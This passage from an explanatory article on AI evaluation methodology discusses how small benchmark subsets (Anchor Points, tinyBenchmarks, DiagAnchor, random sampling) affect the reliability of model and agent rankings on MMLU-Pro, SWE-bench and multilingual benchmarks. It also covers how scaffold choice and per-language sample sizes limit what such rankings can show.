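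With 1,000 questions, Anchor Points had the largest minimum detectable difference of all the methods, probably because its groups become very uneven. On MMLU-Pro, it divided about 6,000 questions into 1,000 groups and ran one question from each. The largest 100 groups averaged about 30 questions each and contained half of all the questions, so the 100 questions run from them determined half of the score. Another 470 groups contained a single question each and together determined only 8% of the score. The groups in *tinyBenchmarks* were more even, with the largest 10% holding about 21% of the questions.

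### Models of the same size

A minimum detectable difference of 5 points matters little when comparing a small model with a large one, but models of the same size are often closer than that. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method had a minimum detectable difference of at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. A subset can still rank some of these pairs correctly, but it falls short of the 80% standard, and for the closest pairs it is little better than a coin toss. Even with 1,000 questions, 21% of the pairs were too close for most methods to meet that standard.

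Identifying the best model is easier than ordering the models in the middle. With 25 questions, two thirds of the score differences between the top model and the others in this group exceeded the minimum detectable difference, compared with one third for a model in the middle. Scores are closer together in the middle, and a model there has others with similar scores both above and below it.

All these models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The largest had 141 billion parameters, and none scored above 59% on MMLU-Pro, so the study leaves out the newer reasoning models that now lead most benchmarks. It also covers only classification tasks such as multiple choice. The random split made the target models similar to the reference models, which favors the selection methods. The results for random sampling are therefore the easiest to extend to other models. For two models near 90% accuracy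 with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of about 2.5 points with 100 questions, and leading models are often closer than that.

### When the leaders are nearly tied

The best model is easy to identify from a small subset only if it has a clear lead. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the top two systems on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, based on results downloaded in July 2026. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 tasks distinguish between any of them.

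Liu and colleagues applied McNemar's exact test to each of the 29 neighboring pairs in the top thirty, and none differed significantly. Neighbors' scores differed by a median of one task, and neighbors disagreed on a median of 61 tasks. If one system wins 31 of those disagreements and the other wins 30, a random subset of 100 tasks puts the leader ahead about 46% of the time, behind 41% of the time, and tied otherwise. A better subset could reproduce the published order more often, but the full results don't support that order.

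Removing the tasks that every leading system solves or fails doesn't help tell neighboring systems apart. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks that distinguished between the top twenty systems, the spread of scores in the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but none of the 29 differences between neighbors became significant, because McNemar's test already excludes tasks on which two systems agree. The test did find significant differences in 14 of 23 neighboring pairs on a larger set of 2,294 tasks, where the systems' scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%.

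### Agent benchmarks with few tasks

Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 250 tasks to draw from. Seven of the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard do, and the smallest has 33 tasks, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026).

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, took completed results from four sets of agent tasks and revealed them in random order, as if each test had stopped early. At each stage, a rule concluded that system A was better than system B by a required margin, concluded that it wasn't, or left the question open. Huang counted a share of the tasks as enough if it met four conditions:

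- At most 5% of the comparisons in which A was not better by the margin ended with the opposite conclusion.
- At most 5% of those in which A was better by the margin did.
- The rule almost never reached a conclusion before the tasks covered every required group, such as each code repository.
- At most 25% of the comparisons stayed open.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of systems | Share needed for any lead | For a 5-point lead | For a 10-point lead |
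|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | about 300 | 276 | more than 95% | 55% | 35% |

So 88 tasks were enough on AppWorld, while SWE-bench Verified needed about 446. Error rates alone would not have shown this difference, because with a quarter of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, the rule met the error limits but left 94% of the comparisons undecided. These results fit what Ling and colleagues' survey concluded, that no fixed share of questions is safe for every benchmark.

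Some of the high shares come from Huang's rule rather than from the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, 75% of the tasks were enough to detect any lead when Huang required one fewer task from each repository. The rule also calculates uncertainty as if the supply of tasks were unlimited, although the goal is to predict the result on a fixed set. Suppose 285 of 300 tasks are finished and two systems' results differ on a fifth of them. Under the rule, neither system counts as better unless it leads by about 12 tasks, even though the last 15 tasks would almost never reverse a lead of eight. A finite-population correction would decide many such comparisons with fewer tasks.

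Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save money. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full run but never covered all the required subject areas. When the evaluator had to decide from these tasks, they reached the wrong conclusion in four of the five comparisons where one system was really more than 5 points better.

A follow-up, *ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026), found that 15% to 25% of the tasks were also enough on OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, where the paper measured progress by running time, too many comparisons were still undecided after 95% of that time.

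Choosing tasks of medium difficulty can give a good overall ranking with fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Across eight benchmarks, the best selection method in each kind of test ordered at least 90% of pairs correctly on average. On a leaderboard of 101 agents, a 10% error rate would mean about 500 misordered pairs, and close pairs are the most likely to be among them. The approach also needs enough medium-difficulty tasks, and SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four.

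### Rankings of models and rankings of systems

An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 29.8 points between nine scaffolds, more than three times the spread of the top thirty scores. Testing on more tasks can show which combination of model and scaffold is better, but not whether the model would keep its lead with a different scaffold.

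Hardy and colleagues measured this with a reliability coefficient, which is 1 if a ranking would stay the same under new conditions of the same kind and 0 if it is pure noise. Across 22 benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for particular combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. With unlimited tasks from one benchmark, the reliability of a model ranking reaches at most

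V / (V + W/a)

where V is the variance between models, W is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and a is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.80 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of current model rankings by at most about 0.10.

For ranking models across different kinds of agent work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

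### Results by subject and language

A subset can rank models well overall but still be poor at identifying each model's weaknesses. A different team, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), tested this in *Beyond Scores and Rankings* on eight multilingual benchmarks with 40 to 42 models each. They sorted each benchmark's questions into as many as 35 capability groups, then checked how many of a model's three weakest groups on the full benchmark were also among its three weakest on the subset. They repeated the check for languages. The table gives average results with 10% of the questions.

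| Method | Correlation with the full ranking of models | Weakest capability groups found | Weakest languages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.94 | 41% | 52% |
| *tinyBenchmarks* | 0.96 | 63% | 61% |
| DiagAnchor | 0.94 | 72% | 64% |

Random sampling misses so many weak groups because each group gets few questions. On the multilingual mathematics benchmark MGSM, a 10% sample has 275 questions across 27 groups, or about ten per group. At 70% accuracy, a score from ten questions has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

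DiagAnchor, the team's own method, asks at least one question from every capability group when there are enough questions, and gives small groups more than their proportional share. It then uses the results of similar earlier models to predict how the model would do on the remaining questions. It found more weak groups than the other methods with 5% or 10% of the questions, but not with 1%. Its advantage for languages was small, perhaps because it doesn't divide the questions by language.

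The full benchmark also may not show weaknesses reliably when a group has few questions, and an automatic labeler with about 87% accuracy sorted the questions into groups. An evaluator who needs reliable results by language should therefore set a sample size for each language. At 70% accuracy, a 95% margin of error of 5 points takes about 320 questions for the overall score, but the same margin for each of 20 languages takes about 320 questions per language, or 6,400 in total.
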